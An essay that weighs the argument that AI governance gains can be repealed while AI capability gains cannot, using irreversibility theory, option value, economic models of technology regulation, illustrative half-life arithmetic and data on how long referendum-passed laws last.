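# The argument that AI governance can be repealed and AI capability cannot

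## The argument and what it assumes

AI governance is the set of laws, executive orders, agencies, treaties and company commitments that constrain how people build and use artificial intelligence. One of the best-known examples in the United States was Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The revocation did not remove the AI capability that companies had developed while the order was in force. Axios' *AI oversight gap could leave a lasting legacy* (2026) reports that American companies went on releasing increasingly powerful models. The chips they had bought stayed in their data centres, and their engineers used the training methods of those years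 to build the next generation of models.

The ratchet argument generalises from this contrast. (A ratchet is a toothed wheel with a catch that lets it turn in one direction only.) It concerns salience, which is how much attention the public and politicians give an issue compared with other issues, and it runs as follows:

1. Salience produces governance gains: laws, orders, agencies, treaties or company commitments that would not exist without it.
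2. Salience also produces capability gains: computing power, trained models or know-how that exist earlier because of it.
3. Later governments and companies can undo the governance gains, either by repeal, which formally ends a rule, or by erosion, which leaves the rule standing with less scope, money or enforcement.
4. Nobody can undo the capability gains.
5. When an action has one effect that fades and another that lasts, the lasting effect should weigh more.

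The conclusion is that raising salience is worth less than it appears to be on the day a law passes. The total effect could still be positive, because a large governance gain that lasts five years could outweigh a small capability gain that lasts forever.

The five premises come from separate debates, and no single author appears to have combined them. AI safety writers have long worried that warnings about AI speed up its development. The point about repeal comes from discussions of how to draft laws. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully*, for example, uses the Biden order to show that rules are fragile when they depend on a friendly president. The idea that lasting effects deserve extra weight comes from environmental economics.

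Premises 1 and 2 are about counterfactual effects, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the action in question. The events of 2023 to 2025 alone can't establish either premise. ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, would have drawn a great deal of investment even if nobody had warned about AI, so the warnings probably didn't cause most of the chip purchases that came after its release. A government facing a product with that many users would likely also have issued some kind of order without the warnings.

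### Three meanings of "irreversible"

Premises 3 and 4 depend on whether people can reverse something. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, complained that the concept of irreversibility remains poorly defined, and that any loss is in a sense irreversible because time runs in one direction. He separated two ideas that the word covers in environmental law. One is option value, which is what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more. The other is the loss of something unique, such as a species. In economics, *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) also applies the word to global warming, altered ecosystems and sunk investments.

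The talk of irreversible AI progress has a similar problem, because it runs together three things that can come apart.

A company that builds a data centre can't get its money back if demand collapses. But this sunk cost is no guide to how long the data centre will matter, because chips wear out and newer ones outperform them. Governance has sunk costs too, since a government that recruits and trains inspectors has spent that money whether or not its successor keeps them.

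Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that make up the model), copies sit on private machines all over the world and no authority can recall them. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes losses that nothing can repair, and also cases in which outsiders can never know whether a repair was sufficient. Published weights fit both descriptions, since nobody could verify that the last copy was gone. Yet a file that exists for ever can stop mattering within a couple of years if better models replace it, just as the text of Executive Order 14110 remains in the archives after the order's repeal.

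In one sense, a change is permanent if the world at every later date differs from the world that would have existed without it. Suppose attention makes investors spend in 2024 what they would have spent in 2026. If every later milestone then also arrives two years early, the effect is permanent. If only the spending came earlier and the two paths meet again in 2028, the effect has ended, even though the money can't be recovered and the chips still run.

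The ratchet argument depends on the last of these meanings. The usual evidence for premise 4 is that money already spent can't be recovered and files can't be deleted, but this doesn't establish the premise. Premise 4 depends on what share of the capability gain is temporary, either because progress slows later or because the same advance would have come anyway.

This also makes the asymmetry a matter of degree, which a half-life can express. The half-life of an effect is the time it takes for half of the counterfactual effect to disappear. An effect that starts at size E with a half-life of h years has size E × 2^(−t/h) after t years. As a made-up example, suppose a governance gain has a half-life of three years and a capability gain has a half-life of twelve. Suppose also that the critical period, the years in which AI systems become dangerous enough for the rules then in force to matter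 most, begins six years after the burst of attention. By then 25% of the governance gain and about 71% of the capability gain are left, so the governance gain must have started out about 2.8 times as large to equal the capability gain. If the capability gain never fades, the required ratio rises only to 4. If the critical period begins after one year, the ratio for the original half-lives is about 1.2, and the asymmetry hardly matters.

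Whether capability is literally permanent matters less in this toy case than the half-life of governance and the date of the critical period. A short-lived rule can also have a permanent effect if it prevents a disaster while it is in force.

### Why attention might feed capability

Premise 2 is the odd one. It is not obvious why warnings that AI is dangerous should make anyone build it faster.

*Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, by Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gives the fullest account of the mechanism. Karnofsky contrasts two frames. In the caution frame, a furious race to build powerful AI could leave everyone worse off, whoever wins, so the sensible steps are to build trust between great powers, discourage governments and investors from pouring money in, and work towards standards and monitoring. In the competition frame, what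 matters is who builds powerful AI first, so the sensible step is to help the right country or company move quickly.

Karnofsky then imagines someone trying to persuade a friend that AI could be enormously powerful within their lifetimes and that building it incautiously could be dangerous. The friend won't care about the danger without believing in the power, so the persuader starts with the power, which is also easier to grasp. The friend accepts that part, never quite takes in the danger, and sets out to make sure that the right people build AI first. Karnofsky worries about this most in national security circles, where he thinks officials are preoccupied with staying ahead of other countries and less interested in dangers that threaten every country. He thinks vague warnings have the same problem, because "dangerous" tends to imply "powerful and important".

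He says he has seen this happen in several significant cases, but he withholds the examples. The evidence for the mechanism is therefore plausible testimony from a well-placed observer, which is much weaker than a documented case.

Race framing, which treats AI as a contest to win, is certainly common, and it turns attention into pressure to build faster. Axios describes policymakers in both American parties who treat AI leadership as a matter of national security and argue that heavy regulation could hand the race to China. Three days after revoking the Biden order, Trump signed *Executive Order 14179* (2025), on "Removing Barriers to American Leadership" in AI. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* recalls that companies spent 2023 professing concern about safety and calling themselves "pro-regulation", and finds that opposition to holding them to account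 has since become stronger than ever. None of this shows that safety warnings caused the race framing. Rivalry between the United States and China over technology is older than the AI debate and would have reached AI without those warnings.

The same worry is also an objection to protest movements that campaign for a pause in AI development. *How Pause AI advocacy could be net harmful*, by Tamsin Leake, starts with Eliezer Yudkowsky's and Nick Bostrom's early warnings that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Many who heard them concluded that nobody should build it, and a few concluded that they had better build it themselves. Leake doesn't regard that phase as a net loss, since it also created the field that studies how to make AI systems safe. But Leake argues that politicians are a different audience, because they work under partisan pressure and most haven't followed the arguments, and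 that governments have more power to do harm here than good. Leake weighs this against the possibility that a campaign gains a few years, and puts the odds that it does net good at about even.

In the comments, the founder of PauseAI, a group that organises peaceful protests for a halt, replied that it was too late to keep attention away from AI. ChatGPT was already the fastest-growing app in history, billions of dollars were flowing in, and everyone had heard that AI was powerful. He credited advocacy with also making worry about disaster and the wish to slow AI down mainstream. He thought campaigners still had to get across that AI carries many risks and not just one, that a pause is possible, and that people need to act. If he is right, attention has already done most of what it will do to speed up capabilities, and more of it would now mainly encourage caution. That would weaken premise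 2 for anyone deciding what to do next. A reply in the same thread was that attention is a matter of degree and governments could still give AI less of it. Another commenter thought that governments could not keep up with private developers, so their interest would barely affect the pace. The boldest claim in the thread, that early advocacy directly helped to found and fund DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, is a single line without evidence.

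A model known as the "valley of doom" combines the hopeful and the fearful views. It plots safety against how "awake" the US government is to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. The curve falls and then rises:

- At low awareness, ordinary worries about jobs, children and deepfakes can build a coalition that slows AI down a bit, and modest safety measures can get through. The founding of Britain's AI Safety Institute is an example.
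- At moderate awareness, officials grasp that AI could give one country a decisive advantage, but they take the threat to be China and not the AI. Restraint then survives only if the logic of national security happens to favour it, which is a fragile hope.
- At very high awareness, officials see the technology itself as the danger, and ambitious steps such as a treaty become possible.

The precedent offered for the middle zone is the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, which failed although its sponsors well understood what the bomb could do. The model has obvious weaknesses. "Awakeness" combines several things in one number, and nobody knows how deep the valley is or where along the curve the world becomes safe enough. Still, it usefully corrects premise 2, in which more salience simply means more capability. In this model, the harm attention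 does depends on where it stops. That is a problem if attention tends to surge and fade, since a campaign that stalls halfway leaves a government at the bottom of the valley. Leicht similarly warns in *Press Play To Continue* that campaigners who press for a pause while the idea is popular risk a lot.

### The case that political will is the scarce thing

Others think all of this gets the priorities backwards. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), argues that good safety practices already exist and that companies leave them unused because nobody makes them do otherwise. He defines political will by four levels that a policymaker can reach:

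| Level | State of the policymaker |
|---|---|
| 0 | Knows that serious people think there is a big problem |
| 1 | Is convinced that AI threatens human survival |
| 2 | Actively pushes for safety |
| 3 | Pushes for safety even at some cost, or alone |

Segerie counts 40 members of the US Congress, about 7%, who have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control over AI, and roughly three who have reached level 3. He also estimates that most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers in the world have never had a serious conversation on the subject. These are his own estimates, and he discloses that he runs a think tank that does this kind of outreach.

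He estimates the possible gain from governance using figures from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who put the risk of AI systems seizing control at about 45% if the world tries no harder than it does today and about 7% under a strong international agreement. Greenblatt has since revised the second figure to about 19%. Even with the revision, a governance gain of that size would far outweigh the harm from most plausible increases in AI capability, provided that the gain was achieved and lasted.

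Segerie responds to the objection, which he credits to Richard Ngo, that raising awareness backfires. He agrees that awareness without concrete demands can lead to racing and to new laboratories such as OpenAI, but says campaigners now have demands ready. He adds that when officials adopt a recommendation without understanding the reason for it, nobody defends it once it becomes inconvenient. If so, governance is short-lived partly because persuasion has been shallow, and the solution is more and better persuasion. Karnofsky also favors raising awareness, despite his fears. He thinks that without any of it the world would have more time left but almost nobody working on the danger, which he judges worse on balance.

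The main reason for doubt is the campaigns' results so far. Tech Policy Press' *The End of the Beginning for AI Policy* finds it unclear whether all the reports and meetings have made comprehensive safety legislation by 2028 much more likely. If that is correct, premise 1 is as doubtful as premise 3, and there is less governance to lose than the ratchet argument assumes.

### What the evidence has to settle

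Much of this disagreement is about quantities that people can at least try to measure. One is how long governance gains last, and whether that depends on their being an order, a statute or an agency. Another is how long capability gains last, after accounting for aging chips, the replacement of older models by newer ones, and diffusion, the spread of models and know-how from the first developer to others.

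The remaining question, which gets much less attention, is whether people win back the governance they lose. Premise 3 treats repeal as final, but governments can also reverse a repeal. The Trump administration is itself a test case. Axios reports that Trump signed an order on cyber defence in June 2026, after models with new abilities to exploit software flaws had "spooked the public and Washington". The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* describes his Executive Order 14409 as a significant shift because it sets up a classified government assessment of frontier models' cyber capabilities, although the approach stays voluntary. The models' new capabilities prompted this change more than campaigners did, so it is weak evidence that advocacy can win back the governance it loses.

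Commenters under *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disagree about how hard rebuilding will be. One says that the Biden administration created lasting Republican opposition to a fairly neutral cause by adopting some of the advocates' proposals. Another replies that Republicans only weakly oppose what Biden supported, and points to Republicans in Congress who had begun to act on protection for AI whistleblowers.

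## Theory: when it matters that a choice cannot be undone

The last premise of the ratchet argument is that a lasting effect should weigh more than one that fades. Economists have a narrower reason for extra caution about irreversible choices, which depends on what people could learn after they choose. That reason does not apply if they would learn nothing, or if somebody else will make the choice for them anyway.

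### Option value

The idea goes back to two 1974 papers in environmental economics, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Henry's *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*. Arrow and Fisher started from the complaint that studies of pollution damage treated uncertain outcomes as if they were known. The standard case is a piece of wild land that someone could develop. Nobody yet knows how much later generations will value the land in its natural state, but people will learn more over time. They can act on what they learn only if the land has not already been developed. Leaving it alone therefore has a value beyond that of the wild land itself, called the option value.

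Suppose, using invented numbers, that building a technology now brings an immediate gain of 5. A year later it turns out either well, for a gain of 100, or badly, for a loss of 80, with equal probability.

| Choice | If it turns out well | If it turns out badly | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now, with no way back | 105 | −75 | 15 |
| Wait a year, build only after good news | 100 | 0 | 50 |
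| Build now, undo it later for 10 | 105 | −5 | 50 |
| Wait a year while a rival builds anyway | 100 | −80 | 10 |

Building now has a positive expected value, so someone who looked only at that figure would build. Waiting gives up the 5 but lets the builder avoid the bad outcome, so its expected value is half of 100, or 50.

A choice being permanent is not enough to justify waiting. If nothing new comes to light during the year, waiting is worth only 10, because the builder faces the same gamble a year later without having earned the 5. The builder should then go ahead today, even though nobody can reverse the choice. When news does arrive during the year, it is worth 40 and the wait costs 5, so waiting is worth 35 more than building now.

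How reversible a choice is also depends on how much value is lost in undoing it. If undoing the technology loses nothing, building now is worth 55, more than waiting. Each point lost in undoing it lowers that value by half a point. At a loss of 10, building now is worth 5 + 50 − 5 = 50, the same as waiting. At a loss of 80, undoing the technology is no better than living with the damage, and building now is again worth 15.

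The last row of the table is the important one for AI. If a rival builds the technology regardless of what the first builder does, and its effects reach everyone, waiting avoids nothing and the option is lost. If the rival builds only with probability p, waiting is worth 50 − 40p, which beats building now as long as p is below 87.5%. This threshold assumes that whoever waited still gets a share of the 100. If the rival keeps all the gains while everyone suffers the damage, waiting is worth 50 − 90p, and the threshold falls to about 39%.

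How long an AI developer can wait before this happens can only be estimated. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses figures from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. By these estimates, the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted. The leader's option to wait would therefore expire after about a year. Someone deciding whether to campaign about AI has even less of an option to wait, because they don't control any of the developers. When the founder of PauseAI argued that it was too late to keep attention away from AI, he was in effect saying that others had already started building.

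### Irreversibility on both sides

Climate policy gave economists a harder case, because there the careful choice is irreversible too. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, but a power company that replaces its coal plants with gas plants can't get its money back if warming turns out to be mild. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, explained that a society that expects to learn more may want to emit less today, in case the pollution does lasting harm, but may also want to spend less on pollution control today, in case the money is wasted.

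So the prospect of learning can justify either more caution or less. In a separate simulation of the greenhouse effect, Kolstad found that lasting damage made no difference and that only the sunk spending mattered. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of global warming fails both of the conditions that economists had used to decide whether learning should make people more careful. They then added uncertainty, learning and irreversibility to an existing empirical model and found that, for most parameter values, society should cut emissions less today if it expects better information than if it doesn't.

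A country that emitted too much in one decade can make up for part of it by emitting less in the next. The irreversibility matters only if the country later wants to emit less than zero. Until then it has a way to correct the mistake, so it has less reason to be cautious in advance.

*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the case for caution holds more widely than economists generally recognise, and that it holds whenever information is worth more to people who have more flexibility. But it fails if people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

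Much of this carries over to AI. If attention brings progress forward by six months, a later six-month slowdown would return the world to the path it would otherwise have followed, without anyone having to destroy anything. The early gain becomes impossible to correct only if the right level of capability turns out to be lower than the level companies have already reached, because companies can stop training new models but can't recall published ones. Premise 4 of the ratchet argument, that nobody can undo the capability gains, is therefore too strong. But the later slowdown may not happen, and race framing makes it less likely.

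The legal scholar Cass Sunstein pointed out that precaution causes irreversible losses of its own. When a patient dies because a treatment arrived two years late, that death is as permanent as any loss a regulator might prevent. Campaigners for AI governance use up political favours to pass a law, and they can't get those favours back if the law turns out to address the wrong risk.

When a government doesn't yet know which rules will work, the ability to repeal them is partly a strength, because the government can try a rule and drop it if it fails. In the ratchet argument, this ability is only a weakness. A rule that nobody could ever repeal would itself be an irreversible choice, and a sensible legislator would want to be surer before passing it.

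### Models of regulating a new technology

Since 2023 several economists have applied these ideas to AI. The best-known model is in Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). The economy in the model has many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows whether the new technology will lead to a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back.

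In the main version of the model, a sector should switch to the new technology when the immediate gain exceeds μ × λ × η × L. Here μ is the current probability that a disaster lies ahead, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, η is the chance that the sector could not switch back, and L is the discounted loss from getting stuck. If every sector could always switch back, η would be zero, and each should adopt the new technology as soon as it was better than the old one.

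As time passes without a disaster, society becomes more confident that none is coming. The best path therefore starts slowly and speeds up. Acemoglu and Lensman work through an example with these assumptions:

- a 20% chance that there is a disaster to come
- an average of 20 years until it arrives, if it exists
- damage between one and five times the output of each affected sector
- a 50% chance that a sector can't switch back

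Their formula for belief then implies that the 20% falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and about 3% after 40. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%.

Under these assumptions, a faster-growing technology should spread more slowly. Damage rises with the technology's power, so faster growth makes a disaster worse. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable relative to the present, so a delay of a few years is a smaller loss. This holds only for large damages. If the damage in a sector is smaller than what the new technology produces there, faster growth speeds up adoption.

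Companies in the model adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. A tax that varies by sector would fix that. Where such a tax isn't practical, governments can help by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. Acemoglu and Lensman urge caution about their conclusions. The 40-to-60-year figure deserves particular caution because it follows from a handful of parameters that nobody has measured.

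The weak point is how people learn. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that they learn as time passes, however little anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this lab learning and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which harms show up only when people use the technology, and show up sooner the more they use it. He compares each with a world in which nobody learns anything:

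| | Adoption that people can reverse | Adoption that they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by doing | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for a pessimist |
| Lab learning | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

An optimist here is someone who would adopt AI on present evidence alone, and a pessimist is someone who wouldn't. If using AI is the only way to find out whether it is harmful, even a pessimist may want to use it to some extent, and may accept an expected loss now in order to learn.

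In the earlier example, suppose the builder can develop any fraction of the technology in the first year, and that if the technology is harmful, the chance of finding out equals that fraction. Nobody can undo what the builder has developed. Waiting, or developing nothing, is then worth 10, because the builder learns nothing, and developing everything is worth 15. The best choice is to develop about 56%, which is worth about 23.

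Gans adds that governments can influence how reversible AI is. Developers tend to converge on a few designs, and by the time a harm emerges, the dominant design may be so far ahead that nobody can switch to a safer one. He recommends public funding for alternative designs to keep switching possible.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine both kinds of learning in a model where a company can raise the level of a technology or hold it steady, but never lower it. They show that an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the level at each date that the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in, gives the best worst-case guarantee. This holds whatever the company privately knows, and whether it cares too little about the harms or stands to gain too much from success. The limit works through option value, since restraint today lets the regulator halt the technology later if the news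 is bad. Their earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) reached a related result, that the best worst-case policy is a regulatory sandbox, which lets companies use a technology freely up to a limit. They are less sure about when regulators should restrain a technology. In hindsight, they think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models was premature, because more powerful systems had done no significant harm and had taught people a good deal.

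They also claim that the adaptive speed limit is the only one of these policies that a regulator would have no reason to abandon later, even without a binding promise. This bears on premise 3 because it suggests that some rules could last, though the model assumes that the regulator's goals never change. The proof covers a regulator who is tempted to change course as the technology advances or as a company tries to game the rules, but not an election that brings in a government with different goals, which is how Executive Order 14110 came to be revoked.

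All of these models concern how fast to use or scale a technology, and none has a term for public attention. They do show that governance can have option value. If attention produces a rule that slows the scaling of AI, the rule is worth more than the harm it directly prevents, because it also gives people time to learn. Repealing the rule gives up both benefits.

### How much is left by the critical period

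Some simple arithmetic handles the rest of the problem, the part that doesn't involve learning. It compares what remains of each effect when the critical period arrives:

Governance benefit = G × 2^(−T/h)

Capability cost = c × d × (1 − w)

G is the number of percentage points by which the rules cut the risk of catastrophe if they are in force during the critical period. T is the number of years until that period begins, and h is the half-life of the rules in years. On the other side, d is the number of months by which attention brings progress forward, c is the added risk per month, and w is the share of the capability gain that proves temporary.

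The following numbers are illustrative. Let G be 2 points, c 0.2 points a month and d six months. If nothing washes out, the cost is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 points. If half does, the cost is 0.6 points. A half-life of four years is about one presidential term, and a half-life of 50 years represents a durable statute. The 50-year figure still has to be checked against statistics on how long laws last.

| Years to the critical period (T) | Half-life of rules (h) | Governance benefit | Benefit minus cost, w = 0 | Benefit minus cost, w = 0.5 |
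|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 1.19 | −0.01 | +0.59 |
| 3 | 50 | 1.92 | +0.72 | +1.32 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.35 | −0.85 | −0.25 |
| 10 | 50 | 1.74 | +0.54 | +1.14 |

Rules only need to last through the end of the critical period. If that period is three years away, a half-life of 50 years gives a benefit of 1.92, and a half-life of 500 years raises it only to 1.99. A half-life of four years gives 1.19, which is much lower, and the gap between four years and 50 grows with the wait. Short-lived rules give less benefit if the critical period lasts several years. If it starts in three years and lasts five, with the risk spread evenly across it, the benefit of a four-year half-life falls from 1.19 to about 0.80.

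With these values, attention does net good if the rules have at least a 60% chance of being in force when they matter, or a 30% chance if half the capability gain disappears. Rules with a half-life of four years meet the 60% threshold only if the critical period begins within about three years, and the 30% threshold only if it begins within about seven. For rules with a half-life of 50 years, the critical period must begin within about 37 and 87 years, respectively. So the ratchet argument is strongest when someone expects a long wait before the critical period and wins only short-lived rules.

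A long wait also gives the capability gain more time to wash out, though, which the table does not show because it holds w fixed. Gan's model of an AI laboratory illustrates how this might happen. The laboratory's computing power quadruples every year. Suppose, as Gan does for illustration, that research speed doubles when computing power quadruples. After a year, the laboratory does twice as much research per month, so a one-off head start equal to a month of today's research is worth only half a month. A year after that, it is worth a quarter of a month. Better AI models also speed up research in Gan's model, but the head start still shrinks because a laboratory without it gets the same speed-up when it reaches the same level.

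In this version w is 0.5 after one year and almost 0.9 after three, and the cost in the table nearly disappears. But this result depends on Gan's assumption that computing power grows at a rate nothing else affects. If attention makes companies buy chips faster, the lead grows over time and w could be negative. We can choose between these cases only by measuring how long compute, models and know-how last.

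When both effects fade, the one that fades more slowly eventually outweighs the other. If the rules have a half-life of four years and the capability gain has a half-life of 12, the benefit of the rules and the harm from the capability gain are equal after about 4.4 years, and after that the harm is larger. If the capability gain fades faster than the rules, a longer wait always favours attention.

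The half-life also has to account for repealed rules that return. Suppose that in any year a repealed rule is half as likely to return as a standing rule is to be repealed. If standing rules have a four-year half-life, the chance that a rule is in force after ten years is about 38%, compared with 18% under the simple formula. The benefit rises from 0.35 to about 0.77, which is still below the cost of 1.2 if no effects fade over time.

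The least certain number is c. The AI Futures Project has proposed capping the catastrophic risk that each leading company may create at, for example, 1% a month, which is five times the 0.2% used here. Its example of a full-speed race, from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly everything, has a 75% chance of catastrophe in 18 months, an average of more than 4 percentage points a month. Other people's estimates are far lower. *Robust Technology Regulation* cites a survey of experts and forecasters in which the 25th and 75th percentile estimates of extreme AI risks differ by a factor of about 100.

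Some of this uncertainty cancels out. Someone who thinks AI is ten times less dangerous should reduce G as well as c, and the comparison comes out the same way. Uncertainty about where the danger comes from does not cancel. Gan separates the danger of having a model of a given power in the world, which builds up with every month, from the danger of moving to a stronger model, which depends on how far capability advances and not on how fast. Bringing progress forward adds months of the first danger but does not add to the second, since the world takes the same steps, only earlier. It does leave less time to prepare for each step. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory that put all its computing power into safety research would halve the risk of its later models every 2.9 months. Normally only 5% goes to safety, so in practice losing a month matters much less than that rate suggests. The value of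 c depends mostly on what people would have done with the month, so it is small if they would have done nothing with it.

### Whether permanence deserves a further penalty

Once h and w have values, the calculation already includes the ratchet asymmetry. A capability gain that never fades has w = 0, and the 1.2 points include the full loss from its lasting forever. Adding a penalty because the gain is irreversible counts the same property twice and can reverse the answer. Multiplying the loss by 1.5 because it is permanent raises it to 1.8, which changes the result for the case with ten years to go and durable rules from +0.54 to −0.06. The condition in Acemoglu and Lensman's model also counts irreversibility only once, by multiplying the expected loss by the chance of getting stuck, with no further penalty.

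Option value is the usual exception, because the formula has no term for decisions that people make after they learn something. Whether to add one depends on how someone arrived at c and G. In the example of the builder, waiting was worth 10 if the later decision was fixed in advance and 50 if the builder could respond to news, so the extra 40 should be added only to an estimate that started from 10. Real estimates of AI risk rarely work through what governments would do with each piece of news, so a separate allowance is often justified, but it should be the value of particular news to somebody able to act on it. For six months of progress, that value depends on what people would have found out in that time and whether any government or company would have changed course as a result.

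The allowance can also favour attention. Governments set up bodies to test AI models partly because the public was worried, and those bodies produce the kind of information that option value depends on. If attention leads governments to create such bodies, it leaves less time for learning but makes learning faster.

One objection is that people are right to fear a permanent loss more than its average size suggests. Acemoglu and Lensman assume a society that is indifferent to risk, and they note that the degree of risk aversion has a large effect on the trade-off between growth and disaster. Risk aversion matters a great deal when comparing AI's economic benefits with its dangers, but much less here, because both sides of the formula measure percentage points of risk of the same catastrophe. A stronger aversion to catastrophe makes each point worse on both sides. The loss of something unique,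 Sunstein's other meaning of irreversible harm, also makes a catastrophe worse whichever side of the formula the risk is on.

A better objection is that nobody knows h or w. Uncertainty about w makes little difference, since the average cost depends only on the average of w, but uncertainty about h matters. Suppose someone thinks a rule is equally likely to have a half-life of four years or 50. With ten years to go, the average benefit is about 1.05, whereas using the average half-life of 27 years would give 1.55. Uncertainty about how long rules last should therefore lower the estimate of what they will do, and people who reason from a typical law will tend to be too optimistic. This helps the ratchet argument, but it only corrects the governance benefit and would apply just as much if the capability gain were temporary.

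The formula understates the value of durability because it treats the two sides as separate, when good rules should also make the extra months of capability less dangerous. Suppose that c is 0.2 when the rules are gone and 0.1 when they are in force. With ten years to go and none of the extra capability washing out, the average loss from that capability is about 1.09 points if the rules have a half-life of four years and 0.68 if it is 50 years. The gap between fragile and durable rules then widens from about 1.4 points to 1.8. Someone who worries that AI progress is permanent therefore has more reason to care about how a law is built, however much attention they decide to seek.

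## Statistics on how long laws, orders and agencies last

In 2023, Zach Freitas-Groff, then finishing a doctorate in economics at Stanford, estimated that a durable law has a half-life of about 50 years. He tracked whether more than 800 state policies put to close referendums in the United States since 1900 were in force in the decades afterwards. He gave the example of Oregon, which had an income tax while neighbouring Washington did not, seemingly because of choices made nearly a century earlier.

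### Close referendums

Freitas-Groff estimated how much winning a vote affects whether a policy is in force decades later. He compared proposals that narrowly passed with proposals that narrowly failed, keeping only those that finished within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing, which was usually 50%. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. A proposal that gets 50.5% of the vote and one that gets 49.5% are probably about equally popular, and small accidents, such as who turned out that day, determine which of them becomes law. If the winners are in force more often decades later, the vote itself probably caused the difference. Counting how many old laws survive wouldn't measure this effect, because a popular law might have passed a few years later even if the first attempt had failed.

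A hundred years after the vote, just under 80% of policies that narrowly passed are in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. The gap is also above 40 percentage points after 20 and 40 years, and it looks much the same whatever the policy's topic or political leaning.

The gap between proposals that passed and proposals that failed starts at 100 percentage points, since only those that passed are law. It shrinks by 60 points over a century, about 20 because some passed proposals are no longer in force and about 40 because some failed proposals passed on a later attempt. Repeal, the subject of premise 3 of the ratchet argument, accounts for at most a third of the decline. The rest happens because the policy would have come anyway, and the effect of a capability gain can also disappear if the capability would have come anyway.

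Policies that lost catch up with those that won mainly in the first years and decades, and after that the gap changes slowly. Freitas-Groff therefore doubts that a half-life is the right statistic. He thinks a narrow win probably keeps a policy in effect for at least 100 additional years on average. People who estimate the value of political campaigns often assume about five years, which he considers too low by more than a factor of ten.

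This early fading matters for AI because the critical period may be only a few years away. A steady half-life of 50 years would leave 87% of the effect after ten years, but the true figure could be well below that. A gap of more than 40 points after 20 years implies only that the gap was at least 40 points after ten. In the earlier example, rules in force during the critical period cut the risk of catastrophe by 2 points, so their benefit after ten years would be between 0.8 and 2 points. The capability gain adds 1.2 points of risk if it is permanent and 0.6 if half of it fades. A law of average durability would therefore reduce risk on balance if half of the capability gain fades, but might not if all of it lasts.

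The 40-point gap measures the effect of passing a proposal that is already on the ballot. Supporters of a losing proposal often try again, and their later wins shrink the gap. Freitas-Groff also estimated the effect of a successful campaign compared with no campaign for the policy at all, and got about 60 points. That estimate assumes that winning has the same effect on a first attempt as on a fifth. The 40-point figure is closer for an AI rule that several groups are already pushing, while something nearer 60 suits an obscure rule that only one group cares about.

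Supporters of land conservation can quickly undo a defeat at the ballot. American municipalities that narrowly reject a conservation measure later hold about 0.5 more referendums, and pass about 0.28 more, than municipalities that narrowly approve one. Because one town can pass several measures, 0.28 is not the share of towns that reverse a defeat, but the figures still mean that supporters often do so. The researchers found no systematic change in how supporters approached the next vote, so better tactics don't seem to explain the reversals.

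### What happens to salience after the vote

Freitas-Groff attributes the persistence to people no longer paying attention. A proposal tends to reach the ballot when interest in it is unusually high. Interest then returns to normal, and neither the people who lost nor those who would now like to change the law find it worth the trouble. He found little support for other explanations. Voters didn't seem to change their minds in response to a policy, and policies didn't seem to gain support over time. There were slight signs of backlash.

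According to the OxTalks abstract of a talk Zach Freitas-Groff gave at Oxford in January 2024, his calibrated model implies that many policies remain in place, or remain unadopted, regardless of popular support. This implies that many policies are out of line with social welfare, according to Stanford IRISS's *Zach Freitas-Groff*, a short summary of his dissertation. The same inertia would protect laws that speed AI up. If attention to AI and its framing as a race led to a subsidy for data centres, or a federal law that stopped states from regulating AI, that law would be as hard to repeal as a safety law.

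Freitas-Groff found that policies that stayed in the public eye were less persistent. Directly affecting more people and getting more news coverage before the election cycle both predicted a shorter life for a policy. The size of the change a policy made did not, whether he judged it on a five-point scale or used official forecasts of its effect on the budget. So a law can matter a great deal and still last, as long as few people are thinking about it. He says the effect of public attention wasn't dramatic but could make a difference in extreme cases.

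AI is probably one of the extreme cases, because attention to it has not fallen since 2023 and it directly affects a very large number of people. The 50-year half-life is therefore likely too long for a prominent AI law, though these data don't show by how much. An obscure technical provision, such as a duty to keep records of large training runs, could well last as long as the average state law.

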